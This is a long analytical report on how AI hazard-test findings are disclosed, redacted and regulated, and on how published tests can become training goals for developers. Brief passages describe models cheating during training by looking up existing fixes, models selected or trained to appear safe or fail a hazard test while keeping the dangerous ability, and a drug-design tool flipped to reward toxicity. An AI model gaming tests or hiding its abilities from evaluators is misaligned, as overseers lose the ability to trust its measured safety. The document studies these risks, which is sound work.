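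Barnes doubts that METR should brief officials privately instead of publishing. She says that people outside the field judge a result partly by how technical experts react to it, and that other researchers need to see the work in order to build on it. These are good reasons to publish findings and enough of the method for experts to check them, but weaker reasons to release the test tasks, or the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of a model. Christiano's colleagues made a similar distinction in August 2023, when they described their tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the design of the agents. Christiano thought they should eventually share considerably more.

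## The view that it depends on what is published

Many people who work on hazard tests think testers should generally do what Christiano's colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude. The public would learn roughly what a model can do and how the testers found out, while the test tasks, elicitation methods and training data would go only to people who need them. Supporters hope this would keep most of the value of the warning and give little help to anyone trying to build the capability. But companies with commercial secrets to protect often decide which details are safe to release.

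### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a test report by who should see them. The Forum is an industry body for leading AI companies, and the tiers reflect its members' early thinking. The Forum worries about "information hazards", meaning facts that would help someone cause harm, and "attention hazards", which arise when a report draws attention to a way of misusing AI. Both hazards concern attackers, and the Forum says little about rival developers speeding up.

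Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, important suppliers and other AI developers. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer or, where appropriate, a government agency. An asterisk in the table marks items that may move to another tier depending on the test result.

| Tier | Information | The Forum's advice |
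|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | Publish, without hazardous detail about the threat |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the general field and perhaps the sub-field |
| 1 | High-level evaluation methods | Describe the type of test; for a benchmark, give one example question without details such as the virus's name |
| 1 | Methods for public benchmarks | Publish in full |
| 1 | Participant profile | Give people's expertise in biology and their experience with the model |
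| 1 | Models tested* | Name them, unless this would point attackers to a poorly guarded model |
| 1 | Task examples* | Publish harmless ones |
| 1 | Analysis methodology* | Explain how the testers calculated their results |
| 1 | Key high-level findings* | Give accuracy, human performance, and the level of risk before and after safeguards |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | Publish in full |
| 1 | Study limitations | State weaknesses, such as low statistical power |
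| 2 | Fully specified threat models* | Share with trusted contacts, but keep the gravest mostly private |
| 2 | In-depth evaluation methods | Share details that are too sensitive or proprietary for the public |
| 2 | Detailed analysis of results* | Share what the scores imply about real harm |
| 2 | High-level model enhancements* | Share elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning |
| 3 | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Keep private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months |
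| 3 | Training data | Keep private any data that made the model better at a biology benchmark |
| 3 | Private datasets | Limit to developers, evaluators and security officials who need them for a decision |

The advice on training data does most to prevent the target effect. Data that made one model better at a biology benchmark would probably do the same for another, so the Forum would not share it even with trusted researchers. But the tiers cover only how to report a test, not whether a developer should release it, and anyone can train on a public benchmark even if the reports on it leave out sensitive details.

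The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many were in favor, because this would help readers interpret a score and let other researchers reproduce it. Others objected that a published method may draw attackers' attention to what a model can do and help them misuse it. The experts reached no consensus, so the Forum put elicitation in Tier 2 and suggested that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation and general principles, such as giving the model tools.

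That compromise works well when a model passes a test, but less well when it fails. Readers of METR's kernel result learn a good deal from knowing that one researcher worked on elicitation for four weeks, and they don't need the prompts. But when a model fails, 200 hours of effort is poor evidence of safety if the testers missed an obvious method, and readers can't spot the omission unless they know what the testers tried.

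The Forum partly recognizes this. Some of its experts argue that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for biology, but outsiders would get the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

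Some of the secrecy in the tiers is also commercial. The Forum lets companies keep custom-made benchmarks out of public reports because they are proprietary, and it lists both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons for withholding training data. A reader who finds a dataset missing from a report can't tell which reason applied.

### Sharing with rivals and officials

Under the Forum's scheme, a rival AI company can belong to the trusted network. That may be fine for virology, where a higher score has little commercial value. It is much riskier for AI research, because rivals are best placed to use the details.

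Shevlane and colleagues sketched a rule for what rival developers should tell one another. A developer would report alignment problems promptly, but on dangerous capabilities it would report only that a model had passed some high threshold. Treating the two differently makes sense. If one company's model deceives its users, another company's similar model may have problems too, and a report of the deception reveals far less about who is ahead than a detailed capability score would.

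Still, news that a rival has passed a high threshold could be alarming enough to start a rush. The rule makes such news rarer and less precise. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is just below the threshold or far behind, so close races should be harder to notice.

Sharing detailed information privately with competitors is also very difficult, both socially and legally, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says competitors mostly learn about each other's work from public documents. She says researchers at AI companies often tell her they read other companies' reports to find out how they handle alignment training or monitoring. If safety practices spread this way, a rule that moves details out of public view will slow their spread. But researchers who read a rival's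 report for its monitoring methods will also read whatever it contains about training.

One list of good practices for AI companies proposes, as a compromise, that they share their tests privately with other developers, the government and outside evaluators, and publish only a small, partly random sample along with transcripts of the model's attempts. Random selection matters because a company could otherwise choose its most impressive examples. With the sample, outsiders could judge whether the test was any good, and the sampled tasks would be the only ones developers could train on. The list is less strict about elicitation than the Forum is. It says that companies may want to keep their techniques secret to preserve an advantage, but that sharing them seems fine for safety, and that the techniques in use were quite basic anyway. That last point is a weak basis for a lasting rule, since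 the techniques may become more sophisticated.

According to the news site PulseAugur, METR's June 2025 note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* suggested that developers share more about their training and about what their internal models can do, even unreleased ones. It suggested that developers could tell governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead of the public when publication would leak competitive information. METR also recognized that a duty to share risks could discourage developers from looking for them. Tiered disclosure doesn't remove that incentive, because a company may be as reluctant to tell a regulator about a dangerous result as to tell the public.

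### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a far harder case than any biology test, because outsiders have a strong interest in the answer but the evidence for it may be useful to every other AI developer.

METR had unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. As usual, METR worked unpaid. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. One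 team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though people still directed the work because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

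The main public evidence is AECI, a composite of benchmark scores that Anthropic adapted from an Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

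Anthropic did allow METR to use scores from models it had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. The internal scores make that argument hard to defend. A competitor would also want these scores to see who is ahead, so Anthropic's redactions can't have been meant to hide its position completely.

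### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. METR's report includes a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

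A reader with only the benchmark analysis can't rule out a headline figure of 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR thought 1.3 was about as low as it could easily imagine and 2 was likely. Much of its reason for preferring these higher figures must be evidence that readers can't see.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is mostly responsible for today's faster pace. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, since METR reported finding none that would stop progress from accelerating further. The significance of the acceleration depends largely on these two findings. If AI is causing it and there are no such bottlenecks, better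 models will speed up the research that produces still better ones. But the present pace may not be unusual if Anthropic merely had a slow period before October 2025.

Cotra tried to work out from the published conclusions how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, and her calculation shows where outsiders get stuck. She treats a model's overall capability as training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose that the growth of compute hasn't changed and that it used to be *k* times as fast as the growth from algorithms. For total growth to double, growth from algorithms must rise by a factor of

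2(1 + *k*) − *k* = 2 + *k*

Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a *k* between a half and one. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in a Cobb-Douglas model, labour has to increase by the square of the factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, since good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

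The result depends heavily on *k*. If compute had been growing twice as fast as algorithms were improving, the factor would be 4 and the increase in labour would be 16-fold. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that would help to settle the value of *k*, but could not describe them. Cotra found some support in informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and self-reported productivity is a poor substitute for the unpublished estimates.

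Publishing everything might not have ended the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that new data may not settle disputes between experts who make different assumptions about how AI research works, although it supports giving outsiders better access to such data. If anything, ambiguity strengthens the case for letting more people see the evidence, because readers can take an evaluator's word for a measurement more easily than for a judgment on which its own team disagreed.

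### Telling a safety redaction from a commercial one

Anthropic has given both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Brinsa describes a post in which Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that the details redacted from METR's assessment were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster. In the same post, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

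In AI research, the commercial and safety reasons for withholding information usually apply to the same facts. A training method that would save a rival six months is worth a lot of money to the company that has it, and releasing it would also speed up the development of dangerous models. So readers can rarely tell why a company removed something from the kind of information that is missing. A redaction made for selfish reasons may still be right, but commercial interest can also lead a company to remove information that wouldn't help anyone build anything.

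Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to contain an example. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That admission includes no method or measurement that a competitor could use. It would have mattered to the public because a doubling of the pace is the capability threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, and the company said on November 10 that it had met that threshold.

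METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report that the acceleration was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have left out its doubts to keep the report simple, but it can't have done so to protect the world from faster AI development.

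A useful check, then, is whether the missing passage would help someone build a more capable model. Only an evaluator with both the redacted and unredacted versions can make this check. METR (2025) had both when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, and it discussed the redactions in its findings. An evaluator with that access could say, for each missing passage, whether it agrees with the company's reason for withholding it. In the November assessment, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

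Evaluators can also list what they had to remove. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, named three kinds of redaction: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

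In the November assessment, Anthropic let METR discuss misalignment freely but heavily cut its discussion of how the company improves its models. This fits a fear of speeding up competitors and the ordinary protection of trade secrets equally well. It fits an attempt to hide bad news less well, because the headline that Anthropic allowed METR to publish was already alarming.

Outsiders could learn more from what a company later does with the material it withheld. A company keeping a method from rivals can still show it to officials who don't build AI. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A company that cares only about the hazard should not much mind a confidential briefing, though it could reasonably worry about leaks. It could also set a date for releasing the material, as the Forum suggests for model vulnerabilities.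 Publishing a method no longer speeds rivals up once they have found it themselves, but embarrassing information may stay embarrassing for years.

Some gaps never appear as redactions, so a rule about marking redactions would miss them. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it, so there was no verified figure to redact. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability. Yet METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, and did not review whether leaving out the evidence was appropriate.

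The ControlAI adviser's worry about access applies to redactions too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the science for themselves and tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. She accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property, and METR did not share its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. She wrote this in September 2026, six weeks before METR published an assessment that fell well short of her standard. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, it too said that evaluators would share evidence as well as conclusions.

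### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making companies explain their redactions. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers send summaries of the risks from models in internal use to the state's emergency services office, not the public. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

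A developer may redact these public documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader should therefore be able to tell whether the company is claiming a trade secret or a danger to the public. But a company with both reasons can cite whichever sounds better, and SB 53 doesn't routinely require it to send the unredacted text to anyone who could check.

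New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The final version largely follows California's law on what developers must publish and what they may redact. The stricter bill that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. It would also have required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat their tests. The public would have learned no more under those provisions, but someone outside the company could have checked what it was withholding.

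Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, officials get more information than the public. Companies that sign the voluntary code send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, largely without redactions. They publish summaries only when, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce such risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from these summaries. This is close to the tiers that METR and the Forum proposed, with a regulator as the trusted party. It works only if the regulator is willing to act on the reports and has staff who can understand them.

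All three sets of rules let developers withhold information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. None would have made the missing parts of METR's assessment public. California requires developers to justify redactions in documents they publish to comply with the act, but this doesn't cover METR's report, which is an outside evaluator's work. Readers know how much is missing because METR negotiated the right to tell them.

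### Restricted findings in cryptography

Developers have also begun to restrict dangerous findings their models make, as well as evidence about the models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They had told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped find, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research, but the statement announced no pause.

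The safety reason is much easier to believe here than in METR's assessment, because an attack on widely used encryption could harm almost everyone. Even so, other researchers and intelligence agencies can learn from the statement that there are weaknesses worth looking for, much as Shevlane and colleagues feared they might from a published test result. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Delay is useful in cryptography because engineers can replace a weak method before attackers learn how to break it, but there is no comparable repair for a training method that speeds up AI research.

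## How a hazard test becomes a training goal

Developers can use a hazard test in many ways, from checking a score to training a model on every task. Some of these uses require much less than the full test, so whether keeping the tasks secret helps depends on what developers would do with them.

### Why a test can double as training material

Most modern hazard tests consist of a set of tasks and an automatic grader. In a capture-the-flag test, the grader checks whether the model has returned the hidden string. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers call a set of tasks and a grader used this way a training environment.

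Companies that supply the tools openly acknowledge that tests and training environments overlap. Prime Intellect, which runs a hub for sharing training environments, describes training environments and tests of AI agents as "the same abstraction". According to NVIDIA's documentation, a grader's scores serve as benchmark results in evaluation and as rewards in training. The training library rLLM lets users load existing benchmarks, such as one on health questions, and choose whether to use them for evaluation or training. These examples aren't hazard tests, but a hazard test with an automatic grader can be used in the same way.

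One common training method compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *m* is the average reward over all the attempts, the model learns from that attempt roughly in proportion to

*r*ᵢ − *m*

Suppose a model tries a task 64 times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is about 0.03. Training weights each attempt by its difference from that average, which is +0.97 for a success and −0.03 for a failure, so it pushes the model hard towards whatever it did in the two successes. If all 64 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

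A hazard test that models always fail is useless for training them directly. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell training environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it and move on to harder ones. Developers also want difficulty to increase smoothly, so that harder tasks come within reach as the model masters easier ones. A hazard test that covers a wide range of difficulty to give early warning is therefore also well suited to training.

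Some hazard tests are much harder to use as training goals. The laboratory trial with 153 people, for example, had no grader that a computer could run thousands of times.

Developers also have plenty of other training material. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A few hundred tasks from a hazard test would add little to this material, unless they covered an ability that nobody else was making tasks for.

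### From watching a score to training on the tasks

The mildest use of a hazard test is to watch the score. A team that sees a rival's model doing better at AI research might put more people or computing power into that area. It needs only the published scores and a rough idea of what they measure. The team doesn't train its model on anything from the test, so any improvement that follows is likely to be real.

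A developer can also run the test on several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. This takes more than published results, because the developer needs scores for versions that nobody else has seen. Part of the gain will be luck. Imagine ten equally good versions, each with a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The best of them will score about 37% on average, though it is no better than the rest. If the versions do differ, the real gain from picking the winner is the apparent gain multiplied by

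variance in ability / (variance in ability + variance from luck)

If the versions' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, the share of the winner's lead that reflects true ability is about 9 / (9 + 21), or 0.3. The winner will score roughly 8 points above the average version but will actually be about 2.5 points better. Choosing among versions also can't produce an ability that none of them had.

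Shevlane and colleagues noticed the same kind of pressure in safety tests. A developer that never trains on a test but discards every model that fails it is still selecting for models that pass. They thought this selection pressure was weaker than direct training, but feared that over many years it could favour training methods that produce models that only appear safe.

Tuning the software around a model can raise its score much more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organization behind a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, describes software from a company called Poetiq that makes a model repeatedly refine its answers. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the puzzles from 31% to 54%, although the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq says the approach worked about as well on Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI found that on one programming benchmark, the surrounding software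 mattered as much as the model's raw ability.

In a hazard test, this tuning is called elicitation. It does not change the model, but an attacker with the same software gets the same benefit, and Poetiq released its software publicly. To see where the model goes wrong, the developer needs repeated scores and usually some sample tasks. The software ARC Prize examined was specific to one field, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. METR allowed for this by measuring the gain from its own tuning on tasks it had not used for tuning.

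Test material can also leak into training data without anyone deciding to use it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories, and OpenAI used it to track abilities relevant to its safety framework. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems. A leak like this can happen whenever the tasks, their answers or close copies are on the web.

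A more deliberate developer can write similar tasks and train on those. A good description of the test may be enough, though a few samples help. Barber and Denain mention training environments based on prominent benchmarks, and others based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a version of which METR used to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2. These examples show that people know how to build such environments, but not that any leading developer has trained on them. One researcher Barber and Denain interviewed said the best people to write training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

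Writing such tasks is cheap for a large company. Barber and Denain's sources put the price at $200 to $2,000 each, so a thousand would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. They also cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computing power to train on each task, which would add $2.4 million for the thousand. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. Tasks that need scarce experts, such as virologists, would presumably cost more. Even so, withholding a hazard test's tasks mainly hinders groups that couldn't afford to write their own.

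Training on the test's own tasks is the most direct method, and it requires the full set of tasks and a working grader. It can raise the score a great deal while making that score almost useless as a measure.

| Use of the test | What the developer needs | Does keeping the tasks secret prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the score | Published scores | No |
| Picking the best version | Scores for its own unreleased versions | Only if evaluators also limit how often they test those versions |
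| Tuning the surrounding software | Repeated scores and usually some sample tasks | Partly |
| Leaks into training data | Tasks or answers somewhere on the web | Yes, as long as nobody posts them |
| Training on similar tasks | A good description, ideally with samples | No, but it raises the cost |
| Training on the tasks themselves | The full set and a grader | Yes |

### Real ability or only a better score

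Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summed up as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a developer trains on a hazard test and only the score improves, people get a false alarm, but the dangerous ability hasn't arrived any sooner. The worry about acceleration applies only if training on the test also makes the model better at the dangerous activity itself.

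Both things happen. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the grader accepts only code that includes a function with a particular name, which the problem's description never mentions. A model trained on the original fix can supply the name and pass, but the name is of no use anywhere else. OpenAI found that models that had been trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, because they had information about such hidden requirements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that some problems in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had graders that let incomplete work pass. Models in training also sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

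But companies wouldn't pay so much for training environments if training on them only improved scores. Barber and Denain write that training on programming tasks has already shown real gains, though one founder told them that skills learned from mathematics tasks don't transfer as well. Gains are more likely to be real when there are many varied tasks and the grader is hard to fool. Improving a hazard test in these ways makes it a better warning, but also makes training on it more dangerous.

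Testers could tell the two kinds of gain apart by keeping some tasks secret. Suppose they write 800 tasks, publish a random half and hold out the other half. A model scores 30% on both halves. Six months later, the developer's next model scores 60% on the public half but only 38% on the held-out half.

The public score has risen by 30 points and the held-out score by 8. About 22 points, or nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain, seem to be specific to the published tasks. Suppose the developer has said it will add stronger safeguards at 50%. Anyone who sees only the public score will think the model has passed that threshold, but if held-out scores normally rise by one point a month, the model is about a year away from it.

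The remaining 8 points aren't all acceleration either. At one point a month, six would have come anyway. That leaves two points, or about two months of extra progress, which may be due to training on the published tasks or to something unrelated, such as more computing power. And two points is too little to measure. With 400 tasks in the held-out half, and treating all the results as independent, the standard error of the 8-point rise is

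√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 400] ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 points. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Testers could be confident that the public score was inflated, but not that publication had sped anything up. With only 100 held-out tasks, they couldn't even be sure that the model had improved.

The 38% may also be too high. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that models can now overfit to private test questions that are too similar to the public ones. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC's puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor colours. The organization couldn't tell whether developers had caused the overfitting on purpose, or measure how much it helped. Testers would need a different kind of test of the same ability to find out whether the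 remaining gain is real.

Real results can resemble the example but are harder to interpret. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model scored 74% to Opus's 79% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a non-public test that CAISI wrote. We would expect a wider gap on the non-public test if DeepSeek had trained towards public tests more than Anthropic had. But PortBench requires a model to translate programs from one language to another, and DeepSeek's model may just be worse at that. DeepSeek's model also trailed by 14 points on a cybersecurity test drawn from an existing platform's challenges, so secrecy can't easily explain all of its weak results.

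Goodhart's law can also work in the other direction. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards has a reason to push a hazard score down. It might train a model to fail the test while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. This would produce a false all-clear, which is worse than a false alarm. Shevlane and colleagues compare this problem, for safety tests in general, to Volkswagen building cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests.

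A memorized answer can be harmful. Knowing the name of a function in someone else's program is useless to an attacker, but the answer to a question about a difficult step in making a weapon may be what the attacker lacks. A model that has learned the answers to such a test has become somewhat more dangerous, even if it has no wider understanding of biology.

### When a penalty becomes a reward

A small change can turn a measure of danger into a goal, as an example from drug discovery shows. Software that designs medicines may include a toxicity predictor to help it avoid poisonous molecules. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had such software when the organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked the company to speak about misuse. The company had never thought about the subject before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence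 could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). For the talk, the team changed the program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer drug research, concludes that the case showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not that the particular molecules were toxic. A rising hazard score leaves the same uncertainty. A program that maximizes predicted toxicity will tend to find molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates, along with molecules that really are toxic. The known weapons among the results suggest that at least some of the molecules it found were toxic.

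In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", remarking that the world already had enough of them. That is a fair point about the counterfactual speed-up, because a longer list of candidates brings an attack little closer if the attacker's main obstacle is making and using a weapon. It is less reassuring about the misuse of safety tools, since the company needed only hours to use a predictor meant to keep people safe for the opposite purpose.

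The company could do this because it already had a program that searched for whatever the predictor scored highly. Similarly, a hazard test is most useful to someone who already has a capable model and the means to train it, as every leading AI developer does.

Urbina's team published its warning but withheld the operational details, and later briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The team also suggested that developers provide models through a controlled online interface and share code and data only on request. The Frontier Model Forum later proposed similar tiers for biology tests.

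### What canary strings and held-out tests can prevent

Test makers who publish their tasks often add a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that marks a file as test material. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly and that test makers also password-protect the files they post.

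A canary string protects only the text it is attached to. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that it had filtered documents with canary strings and exact copies of test questions from its training data. It had also removed any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a test (a token is a short piece of text). Rephrased questions from a mathematics contest called AIME still got through, as did official solutions and answers written by other models. On one AIME question, the model reached a wrong result in its working but then gave the correct answer, 237. Opus 4.5 could also recite a widely used canary string, although it may have learned it from web pages about canaries rather than from a test.

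Canary strings also work only if developers want to keep test material out of training data. Someone who wants to train a model on a hazard test can ignore the string, or search for it to find the test files.

A held-out test offers stronger protection, but keeping one secret is difficult. When only the developer can run a model, an evaluator usually has to send the tasks to the developer's computers, where the company could record them. For this reason, ARC Prize calls one of its sets "semi-private". Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so CAISI avoided this problem by running the model itself. Evaluators also have to limit how often they report scores, since a developer that can get a new score every day can use even a secret test to choose between versions of its model.

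Developers can still train on similar tasks when a test is held out, and this matters more for acceleration than training on the test itself. A model that memorizes 400 published tasks gets an inflated score, but training on 10,000 similar tasks may make a model much better at the dangerous activity. Testing on held-out tasks would reveal the memorization and correctly measure the real improvement, so holding tasks out does more to keep the warning accurate than to slow developers down.

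Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers who publish scores on public tests should release their training data or report how much of each test it contains. If a test is held out, neither the developer nor the evaluator can calculate the overlap, because the developer doesn't have the tasks and the evaluator doesn't have the training data.

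Secret tests may also contain mistakes that nobody finds. When OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, and many had graders that rejected correct answers. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. In a hazard test, a grader that rejects correct answers makes a dangerous model look safe. An evaluator could let a few outside experts inspect a secret test in confidence, or publish the tasks after retiring them, but retired tasks would still be useful to anyone training a weaker model.

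## Which hazard tests developers have in fact optimized

Developers have worked openly to raise scores on tests of AI research and cybersecurity. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the visible effort has gone into making models score lower or refuse to answer. Companies rarely publish what they train on, so the record is incomplete, especially for the leading models, but it is good enough to compare the three fields and to judge roughly how much the tests themselves mattered.

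### How MLE-bench became a contest

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests machine-learning engineering with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the most accurate predictions from a set of data. An AI agent gets the data and up to 24 hours, and a grading program compares its predictions with those of the original competitors. The headline score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, that means finishing in the top 10%.

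A team at OpenAI built MLE-bench to help understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI research. The team suggested using it as a measure in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best agent won medals in 16.9% of the benchmark's competitions. It combined OpenAI's model o1-preview with AIDE, software that another company had built for Kaggle competitions.

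The team thought that scores might rise quickly and that a model able to solve a large fraction of the competitions could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks. It published the code anyway to help research on agents and make the risk of acceleration more transparent. The release included seven extra competitions for developing agents.

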